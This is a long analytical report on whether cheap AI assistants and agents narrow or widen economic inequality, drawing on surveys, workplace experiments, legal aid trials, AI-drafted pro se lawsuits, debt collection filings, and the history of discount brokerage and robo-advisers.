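Much of the income gap in use comes from the work people do, since an assistant that drafts reports is of little use to someone who cleans hotel rooms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in a working paper also called *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones the person did and which ones AI regularly helped with. About 80% of chief executives and personal financial advisers used AI at work, compared with 11% of fast-food workers and 11% of maids and housekeepers.

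*AI at Work* (2026), by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found a similar divide. In the group's poll with Ipsos, 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

However, occupation is far from a full explanation of who uses AI. Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Two accountants with nearly identical jobs may well differ in whether they use it.

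AI companies' own records are less useful for comparing rich and poor. Anthropic and OpenAI publish analyses of what people do with their chatbots, but the classifiers usually sort conversations without data on the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into the category "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations held by only 2.4% of workers. The records also contain nothing about people who don't use the services.

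The regional differences are large. The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) reported growing evidence that AI was helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. According to Frazier's summary, the article shows that rich people in affluent areas use AI more while "disadvantaged regions have lagged behind". Heavier use in affluent areas doesn't show that AI raised incomes there, because those areas already had more of the jobs that AI suits.

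Geographic differences in AI use also reflect education and age. *How AI is fueling digital divide* (Joslyn, 2026) reports Microsoft's estimates for Kansas. Douglas County, home to a major university, had the state's highest rate of AI use at 57.2%, while ten rural counties were well below 15%. Riley County, another university county, was ahead of Johnson County, which is part of a large metropolitan area with many knowledge-based businesses. Students often have low incomes, so differences in AI use between places don't simply follow wealth. Ford and Ford likewise found that living in a metropolitan area made almost no difference to adoption once they allowed for education, income and age.

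The evidence on firm size is older. Ford and Ford cite a study of 850,000 American firms in 2018, which found that larger and younger firms were more likely to use AI. At that time, a small firm couldn't subscribe to a general-purpose model for $20 a month. According to IANS's *US* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that competition among AI companies had kept access relatively broad, but warned that smaller businesses could struggle to get comparable technology if a few developers came to dominate.

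### Why people don't use AI

Ford and Ford conclude that the AI divide is a problem of skills and education, not of access. They have two good pieces of evidence. Among people who already used AI, income made little difference to how many purposes they used it for, except in the highest income group, but education still mattered. And about a third of the non-users who gave a clear answer had deliberately opted out, with rich and poor non-users equally likely to have done so.

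According to The Decoder, 44% of high earners didn't use AI at all in spring 2026, which makes them the clearest example of people who lack interest rather than money. A survey of 100,000 Danish workers, which Ford and Ford cite, found that telling people what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. The main obstacles non-users reported were employer restrictions and the need for training.

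Employers' rules may greatly affect whether lower-paid office workers use AI. Based on the work medical secretaries do, Bick and colleagues would have expected 61% of them to use AI, but only 17% did. For bank tellers, the figures were 52% and 18%. Compliance requirements and confidential data probably explain part of the gap, and a free subscription wouldn't remove either obstacle.

Still, Ford and Ford's conclusion goes too far. The richest households remained 21 percentage points more likely to use AI than the poorest, even after adjusting for education. Price can't explain much of that gap, because good chatbots were free in 2025. It could matter more for agents, since ChatGPT's free plan doesn't include one. Counting how many purposes a household uses AI for also hides differences in value, because recipes and bedtime stories count as much as tax planning and salary negotiations.

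Experience may be the most important difference between users and non-users. Bick and colleagues found that the task a worker was doing explained about 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13%, but accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. They didn't include income, so their result doesn't show that income is irrelevant.

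The researchers think that people spend time and effort once to learn what AI is good for, and then apply it more widely. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks, on average, than newer ones. Early users might just be keener, so the researchers also compared people whose other tasks were ones AI is commonly used for with people whose other tasks were not. They estimated that increasing the share of a person's other tasks done with AI by 10 percentage points raised the chance that the person would use it for a given task by 5 to 7 points.

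This kind of learning gives an advantage to early users, who tend to be better educated. How long the advantage lasts depends on whether latecomers can also learn the same things within a few months, and whether agents become so easy to use that there is little to learn.

### When everyone has the same assistant

In several experiments, people of different ability used the same AI tool. In the best known, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support workers at different times, which let them compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 30% or more, while the most experienced hardly improved.

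Leigh adds that someone with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as someone with more than six months' experience without it. The assistant had learned from millions of past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, so it passed their methods on to beginners. If a novice used to resolve two problems an hour and a veteran three, a 30% improvement by the novice alone would cut the veteran's lead from 50% to 15%. Pay would become more equal only if employers responded by giving novices larger raises than veterans.

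The support workers all had similar jobs, so the study is less informative about society as a whole. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) covers a more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, read several sources about a business problem, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

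The researchers counted people as more educated if they had completed over half of a degree or other post-school course. Without AI, this group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group, which puts its average member ahead of roughly 70% of the less educated group. With AI, the lead fell to 0.139 standard deviations, about a quarter as large.

The same results also show what happens when only one group has AI:

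| Who has the assistant | Lead of the more educated group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 |
| Everybody | 0.14 |
| Only the more educated | 1.38 |
| Only the less educated | −0.69 |

On this task, access to the assistant mattered more than education. The gap between more and less educated people nearly closes if everyone has the assistant, but becomes two and a half times as large if only the more educated have it.

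Actual use is somewhere in between. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 78% of graduates and 50% of people with a high school education or less used AI. In the Argentine experiment, the average gain from AI was 0.834 for the more educated group and 1.242 for the less educated group. If the two groups had used the assistant at the poll's rates, and users had gained their group's average, the more educated group's lead would have been 0.548 + 0.78 × 0.834 − 0.50 × 1.242, or about 0.58. That is slightly more than the lead of 0.548 without AI, so the difference in use would cancel the whole equalizing effect.

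This calculation is rough because it combines American polls with an Argentine experiment, and the two define education differently. People who choose to use AI may also gain more from it than people whom researchers assign to use it. But the calculation shows why an experiment with equal access can't by itself establish that AI is narrowing gaps.

### When stronger users gain more

Otis and co-authors found a very different result in a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs access to AI-based advice and measured their revenues and profits. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, access had no significant effect on average, because owners whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. The gap between the two groups therefore widened, although they had the same tool.

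The difference between the studies probably comes from how much the user had to decide. A support worker has one customer with one problem, and the assistant suggests replies that have worked before. The Argentine participants also had a defined problem and all the information they needed to solve it. A business owner who asks how to increase profits may get ten reasonable ideas and then has to work out which suits her shop.

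An AI assistant might suggest that a shop owner buy $500 of extra stock before a holiday. If the stock sells, she makes $150, and if it doesn't, she loses $200. An owner who knows her customers well might follow this advice only when the stock has a 90% chance of selling, for an average gain of $115. One who misjudges demand might follow it when the chance is only 50%, for an average loss of $25. A third owner might have excellent judgement but not have $500 to spend on the stock.

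The studies also measured success differently. The support study counted resolved problems, the Argentine study graded written answers, and the Kenyan study measured money. A better plan doesn't necessarily bring in more money, especially if competitors are improving their plans too.

In contests, AI may also give more help to people who are already skilled. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of a university debating competition in which abler participants gained more from AI. Among management consultants, by contrast, they report that AI improved performance by 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half, on tasks within the AI's abilities.

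Even studies of the same occupation have had conflicting results. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers, while those early in their careers hardly benefited. One possible reason is that companies in the experiments provided the tool and assigned much of the work, whereas elsewhere experienced developers benefit from being better at choosing what to use AI for and at spotting its mistakes.

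### From assistants to agents

Most of this evidence is about assistants. On well-defined tasks, an agent should help less skilled users even more than an assistant does, because their own writing and arithmetic skills would matter less.

The Argentine experiment offers some support for this. Participants who relied heavily on the AI did well even if they put little time and effort into the task, which is close to delegating it. More educated participants still did slightly better with AI, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with it better. An agent that interviews its user, as Claude did in Project Deal, could reduce that advantage.

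In a follow-up exercise without AI, participants had to identify the cause of the problem again and recall details of the case. Among those who had relied heavily on the assistant, people who had also worked hard on the original task did much better. So someone who delegates everything to an agent may get a good result but understand too little to notice when a later one is wrong.

Agents could also take over some of the judgement that separated successful Kenyan entrepreneurs from struggling ones. An agent with access to a shop's sales records might predict demand better than the owner can. If so, better AI would reverse the Kenyan result, and poorer owners would gain most. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which improvements in AI can first raise inequality and then lower it, or the reverse, depending partly on how workers' skills in different tasks are correlated.

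But people would still differ in what they asked their agents to do and how much they could afford to lose. In the Camry experiment, results were at least as unequal when agents bargained as when people bargained for themselves. The task was narrow, and assistants helped novices most on narrow tasks, but bargaining may be different because the two sides are competing.

The results from customer support therefore apply best to jobs such as claiming a benefit or disputing a wrong bill, where the goal is clear and a good agent can check its own work against published rules. Asking an agent to grow a business is closer to the Kenyan experiment. A struggling owner who uses an assistant has to order the extra stock herself, which gives her a chance to reconsider, whereas an agent with access to her bank account could spend the $500 on stock before she considers whether anyone will buy it.

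## Lawyers: does a modest adviser help against a better one?

The history of lawyers is the nearest thing to a test of whether a modest adviser helps against a better one. People with unequal lawyers have long faced each other in court, and governments have for decades paid for a minimum level of representation through legal aid and public defenders. Some of the evidence comes from randomised trials.

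### What repeat players have besides lawyers

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided the parties to lawsuits into repeat players and one-shotters. Repeat players, such as landlords, insurers and debt collectors, go through many similar cases, while one-shotters, such as tenants and accident victims, may go to court only once. Repeat players tend to have better lawyers, but Galanter thought they would have an advantage even if both sides' lawyers were equally good.

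He restated their advantages a year later in *Afterword*. The table's first column follows his list, and the second is a rough judgement of how far a better adviser could offset each one.

| Advantage of a repeat player | Could a better adviser supply it to a one-shotter? |
|---|---|
| Expertise and low start-up costs | Mostly |
| Informal relations with court staff | Partly, if the adviser is a local lawyer |
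| Credibility in bargaining | Partly |
| Writing the contract in the first place | Rarely, since most people seek advice after signing |
| Risking a loss in one case to gain over many | No |
| Settling or fighting cases to shape the rules, and lobbying | No |
| Spending money so that favourable rules take effect | No |

Choosing which cases to fight may be the hardest of these to copy. Suppose a landlord charges each of 200 tenants a $300 late fee that a court would probably strike down. One tenant sues, and the landlord offers her $1,000 to drop the case. That is more than three times what she lost, so even a brilliant lawyer acting for her alone would advise her to accept. If she does, the landlord keeps nearly $60,000 in fees from the others, and no court rules on the fee.

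A tenant who has lost her receipts is at a disadvantage against a landlord with a ledger of every payment. An AI agent that kept her letters, photographs and bank statements in order could remove much of that disadvantage at very little cost.

Galanter also collected figures on who sues and who wins. In civil courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee, organizations sued individuals in 40% of cases, and individuals sued organizations in 14%. The organizations won completely in 65% of their cases and the individuals in 20% of theirs. So for every hundred lawsuits, organizations won 26 complete victories over individuals, and individuals won 2.8 over organizations. Organizations sued about 2.9 times as often and were 3.3 times as likely to win when they did. Better representation for individuals would mostly affect the win rates. Some of the difference in win rates surely reflects easier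 cases, such as well-documented debts, although business and government plaintiffs did better in almost every common type of case.

Galanter asked whether one-shotters could do better by acting together. If one company's agents advised 150 of the 200 tenants, the company could notice that the same clause appeared in every lease and help the tenants challenge it jointly. That would make the tenants something like a repeat player. But the company would need the tenants' permission to combine their records, and some reason to take on the landlord.

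### Trials of free lawyers

People with lawyers win more often than people without them, but lawyers also choose winnable cases, so a simple comparison exaggerates their effect. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which tenants a legal aid office would offer to represent. The trial covered 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts District Court. About two-thirds of the tenants who got the offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who didn't. In the cases where money was the main issue, tenants who got the offer received payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

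However, almost all of the tenants in the comparison group had help from a staff lawyer in preparing their answer to the landlord's claim and their requests for evidence. They lacked someone to use those documents on their behalf. With only 129 cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough calculation puts it between 17 and 50 percentage points.

A second trial by the same researchers, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), instead found no statistically significant benefit from an offer of full representation in a Massachusetts Housing Court. The comparison group there could get similar help with documents, plus a referral to a programme that provided a lawyer for the day of the hearing.

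In an earlier trial by Greiner and Pattanayak, law students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau offered to represent a random selection of people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Of those who got the offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed decisions, which matters to someone waiting for benefits. The trial measured the effect of an offer, not of having a lawyer, and some claimants in the comparison group found representation elsewhere.

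Results from New York City are closer to those of the first trial. In a randomised experiment published in 2001, Seron and colleagues found that courts entered final judgments against 22% of tenants who got help from a lawyer and 51% of those who didn't. In 2017 the city became the first in the United States to pass a right to counsel for low-income tenants facing eviction, and it introduced the programme one group of postcodes at a time. Cassidy and Currie (2023) used this staggered rollout to compare similar tenants with and without the programme. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession in court or face an eviction warrant, and judges ordered them to pay less.

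### Why the results differ

One reason is that the unemployment trial left less room for improvement. Claimants won 72% of the time without the offer, so even a perfect lawyer could have added only 28 points, compared with about 67 in the District Court trial. The officials who hear unemployment appeals are also supposed to question both sides and establish the facts themselves, which does part of a lawyer's job for anyone without one.

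The two eviction trials differed in more ways than the court. In slides comparing them, Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court provider as seeking out tenants early and screening them individually, and its lawyers as aggressive and confrontational. In the Housing Court trial, tenants had to ask for help, nobody screened them, and the lawyers acted more like deal brokers. A lawyer for the day may also help a great deal when most cases settle that day. Any of these could explain the difference in results, and two small trials aren't enough to tell which does. Since both comparison groups had some help, the Housing Court result doesn't show that lawyers are useless to tenants.

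Help with documents alone looks less promising. In a study of one California court, all the tenants had help drafting their response to an eviction suit, and this help had no measurable effect on how their cases ended, according to a summary by LegalAidResearch. That study wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the trials. But it fits the District Court result, where tenants with well-prepared documents but no representation lost their homes twice as often as tenants with full representation.

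This distinction matters for AI because drafting was the first legal task that chatbots did well. A chatbot's help resembles what the comparison group got. An agent that tracked deadlines, collected evidence and negotiated with the landlord's lawyer would be closer to full representation, except that it couldn't speak for the tenant in court.

### Legal aid as a public floor

American law guarantees a lawyer to poor people in serious criminal cases, but not in most civil ones. The criminal guarantee, which dates from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, shows how little help people can get when the law guarantees an adviser but not the adviser's quality. A 1973 standard allowed a public defender 150 felony cases a year, which leaves about 14 hours per case in a working year of 2,080 hours. A 2023 study led by the research organization RAND recommended 35 hours for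 even the least serious felonies, more than twice as long.

The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the main federal funder of civil legal aid, makes grants to local offices. Households generally qualify for help if their income is at or below 125% of the federal poverty line, which covers about 50 million people. Congress gave the LSC $560 million for 2024, or roughly $11 per eligible person, which is less than a month of ChatGPT Plus costs. Legal aid offices also get money from states, foundations and others, but the total is small compared with the need.

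The Legal Services Corporation's 2022 *Justice Gap* report estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. Legal aid offices funded by the corporation turned away about half of the requests they received. But most people never ask for help, and many don't think of an eviction, a debt or a denied benefit as a legal problem, so a lack of lawyers explains only part of the 92%.

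New York's programme ran into a similar limit. After the pandemic moratorium on evictions ended in 2022, cases came faster than legal aid offices could hire lawyers, and many tenants with a right to counsel went to court without a lawyer. A token allowance like Frazier's would avoid this particular shortage, since an AI company can run more copies of an agent much faster than a city can train more lawyers.

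### AI in legal aid offices

Legal aid offices have been quick to use AI. In a survey by the legal software company Everlaw and several partners, 74% of legal aid organizations were using it (LawSites, *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers*, 2025). The figure for the whole profession was 37%, but it comes from a different survey, and Everlaw has an interest in finding that lawyers want AI. Still, it seems that the lawyers with the fewest resources aren't the last to adopt the technology, contrary to what the pessimistic case might suggest.

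For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid professionals, then gave 91 people access to AI tools for a month. Afterward, 90% of participants said they were more productive, although only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. The participants judged their own productivity, and the study didn't follow their clients' cases.

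Suppose legal aid offices handled all of the 8% of legal problems that get enough help. If AI made every office 25% more productive, the share would rise to 10%. Even if AI doubled their output, it would reach only 16%. Chien and Kim think the greatest potential may lie in tools that legal aid lawyers design and supervise but clients use directly, because such tools could reach many more people than a lawyer with better software.

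### More lawsuits without lawyers

Many people have gone to court without waiting for legal aid. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with at least one party without a lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The annual number of such cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 before 2023 to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

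The increase was largest in relatively simple kinds of cases, such as civil rights claims, and nearly absent in patent and product liability cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings by people without lawyers began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while household debt and missed payments were growing. Federal agencies also cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. An expert at the National Center for State Courts makes a similar argument in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, noting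 that such filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law puts the rise at 42% for 2008 to 2012. Even that is well short of 79%, so hardship alone seems unlikely to explain the recent increase. AI probably accounts for a good part of it, but nobody knows how much.

AI detectors can also give very different results depending on their settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes one that flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings in which judges had found invented citations, and estimated that more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San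 Francisco. The sample excluded debt collection cases, where the plaintiffs are mostly companies.

### How those lawsuits ended

Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing:

| Outcome for people without lawyers | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

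They conclude that outcomes have barely changed. Georgetown Law sees fewer losses and more settlements in the same numbers, which might mean that AI is helping. The case counts partly support both views. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Hundreds more people therefore get something each quarter, but there are roughly two and a half extra dismissals for every extra settlement. Filing costs $405 unless the court waives the fee. The records don't show how much the settlements were worth, so we can't tell whether filing left people better off on average.

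*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. It identified them by style rather than with a commercial detector, flagging complaints with even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI tends to overuse. The flagged complaints cited the law more often, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0%. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but this difference means little because only 47 flagged cases got that far.

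The court records can't show whether AI made these complaints worse, because AI may also have changed who files them. People with strong cases are more likely to find a lawyer, who may take the case for a share of the winnings. AI may mainly bring in people whose cases no lawyer would accept, and their complaints might have failed even more often if they had written them alone. A randomised trial could separate AI's effect on the quality of complaints from its effect on who files them.

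Poor people are suing without a lawyer more often than before, but the increase has been much larger among people with somewhat more money. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's quarterly totals, those rates imply that cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. Waivers were about as common in the flagged complaints as in the others.

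Shah and Levy found that the increase was in cases with a self-represented plaintiff, which nearly doubled from 19,705 to 39,167 a year. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This is a serious limit because tenants facing eviction and people with old debts are usually defendants.

### What the filings cost other people

Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to answer. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. An employer facing a $15,000 bill to get a claim dismissed may prefer to settle for $5,000, whatever the claim's merits. AI therefore gives individuals some bargaining power, whether their claims are good or bad. Mortgage companies have complained of suits full of debunked arguments and fabricated citations (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated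 lawsuits is causing servicers pain*).

Extra filings also affect other litigants, since courts can't easily hire more judges. By mid-2025, federal cases involving people without lawyers had 38% more filings and orders in their first 180 days than before AI, and cases with lawyers had 23% more. Both sides are writing more, but cases end no faster, as one would expect in a contest where both sides' costs fall together. In October 2026 Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts can't give an unlimited audience to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). If judges respond by reading such filings less carefully, people with good claims and no lawyer would lose most.

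Fabricated citations have made judges more suspicious. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide count of court cases involving errors generated by AI. The count had passed 1,200 by April 2026, with about 800 in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700. Both lawyers and people representing themselves make these mistakes, but a lawyer can look up every case in a database before filing. Many people without a lawyer can't do this or don't know that they should.

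### Good answers are not enough

The quality of AI's legal answers no longer seems to be the main obstacle. In a Stanford study, professors from 14 American law schools wrote 40 questions of the kind that first-year contracts students ask. The professors and two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered them. The professors then compared answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's 75% of the time (beSpacific, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*). They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

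Both products came out in 2025 or earlier, and anyone could use them cheaply or for free. Frazier takes the result as a sign that such AI might give people without much money a chance in court. That is plausible for the part of a case that involves understanding the law. But the students' questions already contained the relevant facts. A tenant may not know that the date on the notice matters more than the broken boiler, so she may never mention the date. Professors also judged which answer would teach a student best, and no opposing party was trying to prove the answers wrong.

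A good answer isn't always enough to get a good result, just as help with documents wasn't enough in the eviction trials. Agents could close some of this gap by asking for the notice, checking the date and filing a response before the deadline. No trials seem to have measured whether they do.

### What the stronger side does with AI

In May 2026 Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, set aside $500 million to build its own AI platform. Tom Martin calculates in *The AI Law Professor* that this comes to about $100 million a year, or 1% of the firm's revenue. That annual sum is nearly a fifth of what Congress gave the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) for the whole country in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reported that more than 250 of the firm's lawyers and 180 engineers and data scientists are involved.

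Yet the first product, which Kirkland built with the software company Palantir, helps private equity firms raise money (Bloomberg Law, *Kirkland, Palantir Launch AI Tool Targeting Fund Formation Work*, 2026). It doesn't put tenants at a disadvantage in eviction cases. A firm like Kirkland mostly faces other expensive firms, so much of its spending may give rich clients advantages that offset one another, or make their deals cheaper. The spending could still widen the wealth gap by enriching those clients, though more because they own capital than because they win in court.

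Debt collection is a much better place to look for the stronger side's gains. The cases are small and nearly identical, so the cost of preparing each one matters a lot. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer. LVNV Funding alone brought 23% of the 2025 cases in the four states that had figures, and its yearly filings there had grown almost fivefold since 2019.

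Debt collectors filed more than 182,000 claims in two Los Angeles-area counties in 2025, nearly 30% more than the year before, according to Legal Newsline. The increase of about 40,000 is almost as large as the total number of federal cases nationwide that involved someone without a lawyer. The analytics company that produced the figures lists automation, AI and economic pressures among the causes. As with the individuals' lawsuits, nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI.

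The two increases have very different effects. When an individual sues a company, the company's lawyer answers, and the judge usually dismisses the case. When a company sues an individual over a debt, most defendants never respond, so the company wins by default. NCSC's *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* quotes the writer Keith Porcaro on what happens when such claims contain errors, which he calls "garbage in, garnishments out". Cheaper paperwork can therefore make money for a debt collector without a contested case, but an individual plaintiff still has to persuade a judge.

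Courts could reduce this advantage without giving anybody a lawyer. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require collectors to file proof of the debt and courts to check it. Pew notes that courts in three states with similar rules may not be checking thoroughly, which illustrates Galanter's point that winning a rule doesn't ensure it takes effect. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford on AI that helps staff review debt claims. In early evaluations, reviewers with the tool made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time. More accurate review benefits every defendant, including those who never open the letter about the lawsuit.

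### Who may give legal advice

Nearly every American state prohibits the unauthorized practice of law, which generally includes advising someone on their case without a licence. The rules protect people from incompetent advisers, a real danger, as the fabricated citations show. But the rules also affect the two sides unequally. A law firm can use any AI it likes because a licensed lawyer takes responsibility for the work. A charity that offers tenants an agent risks breaking the law unless it can pay a lawyer to supervise.

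The rules can restrict even simple legal help. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train people who weren't lawyers to help debt defendants fill in a one-page answer form. A federal judge allowed this in 2022, but an appeals court set the order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a different legal test. Chien and Kim suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which a state lets new services operate under supervision, and a voluntary seal of approval for legal aid bots. General chatbots meanwhile answer legal questions for millions of people, so the rules may be holding back specialized services more than general ones.

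### Who has gained more so far

The evidence suggests that cheap AI has not yet helped the weaker side in court more than the stronger one. It has probably helped many people start lawsuits, and some of them got settlements they would otherwise have missed. But it hasn't measurably raised their chance of winning, and it has done little for people who are being sued. Debt collectors can profit just by filing more claims. This judgement is tentative because most of the data end in 2025, when people were using chatbots rather than agents, and because no one has isolated AI's effect on either side.

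Outcomes could change quickly in cases that the stronger side now wins because the defendant never responds. Suppose a debt buyer sues for $600. If the defendant files an answer, the buyer would have to spend $500 on lawyers to try to prove the debt, with a 50% chance of success. The average return would be only $300, so the buyer drops the case. A very basic agent that noticed the lawsuit and filed a one-page answer would save its user $600, however good the buyer's lawyers were.

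But the debt buyer is a repeat player, so it might pursue a few such cases at a loss to discourage other people from answering. It could also use AI to prove its claims more cheaply, and if the cost fell below $300, it would be worth fighting them all. The defendant would then need an agent that could both answer the case and win it.

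## Brokers and tax advisers: what cheap services changed

Stockbroking and tax preparation are more useful than law for seeing what happens once an expert service becomes cheap, because legal help is still expensive. Americans can now buy shares without paying commission, and millions file simple tax returns for free.

Wealth gaps didn't narrow as these services got cheaper. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found that the richest 0.1% of Americans held about 20% of the country's wealth, and that inequality at the top had more than doubled in three decades. Other things therefore mattered more than cheap services, though the gap might have grown even more without them.

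### How buying shares became free

Until 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions, so they couldn't compete for small investors on price. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended this system on May 1 that year. Pension funds and other large investors got big discounts almost immediately, while many small customers of traditional brokers paid about as much as before. Small investors gained later, first from discount brokers such as Charles Schwab, which offered trades without advice, and then from online brokers in the 1990s. In October 2019, Schwab and its main rivals cut their online commissions on American shares to zero.

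Index funds probably did more for small savers than cheap trades did. An index fund buys all the shares in an index, such as the S&P 500, instead of trying to pick the best ones. Vanguard opened the first one for the general public in 1976, and large index funds now charge around 0.04% a year, or $2 on savings of $5,000. If shares return 5% a year, then over 30 years $10,000 grows to about $42,700 in such a fund, but to about $32,000 in a fund that charges 1%.

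A billionaire who wants the return on the S&P 500 can't buy a much better index fund than a small saver can. The fee is a percentage of the amount invested, so small savers avoid the fixed costs that make expensive agents worthwhile only for large fortunes. But index funds don't help people with no savings, and the bottom half of American households own hardly any shares.

### When cheap trading does harm

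In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year. The average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 in the accounts of the most active traders.

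Most of the difference came from trading costs, so the same behaviour should be less expensive now that commissions are zero. But cheap and easy trading may encourage people to trade more. In a second study, published in 2002, Barber and Odean followed 1,607 investors who switched from telephone to online trading. These investors beat the market by more than two percentage points a year before switching and trailed it by more than three afterwards. Some of that decline was probably due to earlier good luck not lasting, since people may be more likely to switch after a good run. But the investors also traded more often and more speculatively after switching.

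Many brokers that charge no commission make money by selling their customers' orders to trading firms, so they earn more when customers trade more. An AI agent funded in a similar way might act on every hunch its user has, when a better agent would talk her out of most of them.

### Automated advisers and small accounts

Many small savers couldn't get anyone to manage their money. According to InvestmentNews' *UBS slashes investment minimum for robo-advice*, large firms spent decades pushing their advisers away from small accounts and paying them to pursue the most profitable clients. Robo-advisers, which choose and rebalance a portfolio automatically, can serve small accounts much more cheaply. The five largest in the United States managed $283 billion in 2020, up from about $30 billion in 2015.

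Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied what happened when the robo-adviser Wealthfront lowered its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 in 2015. The share of its investors who came from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution, with about $1,000 to $42,000 in wealth, rose from about 15% to 31%. Before the change, most new investors in this group put in exactly $5,000, and afterwards most put in less, so the old minimum had been an obstacle.

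The researchers found no change among the poorest fifth. Even $500 is a lot to invest for someone with less than $1,000.

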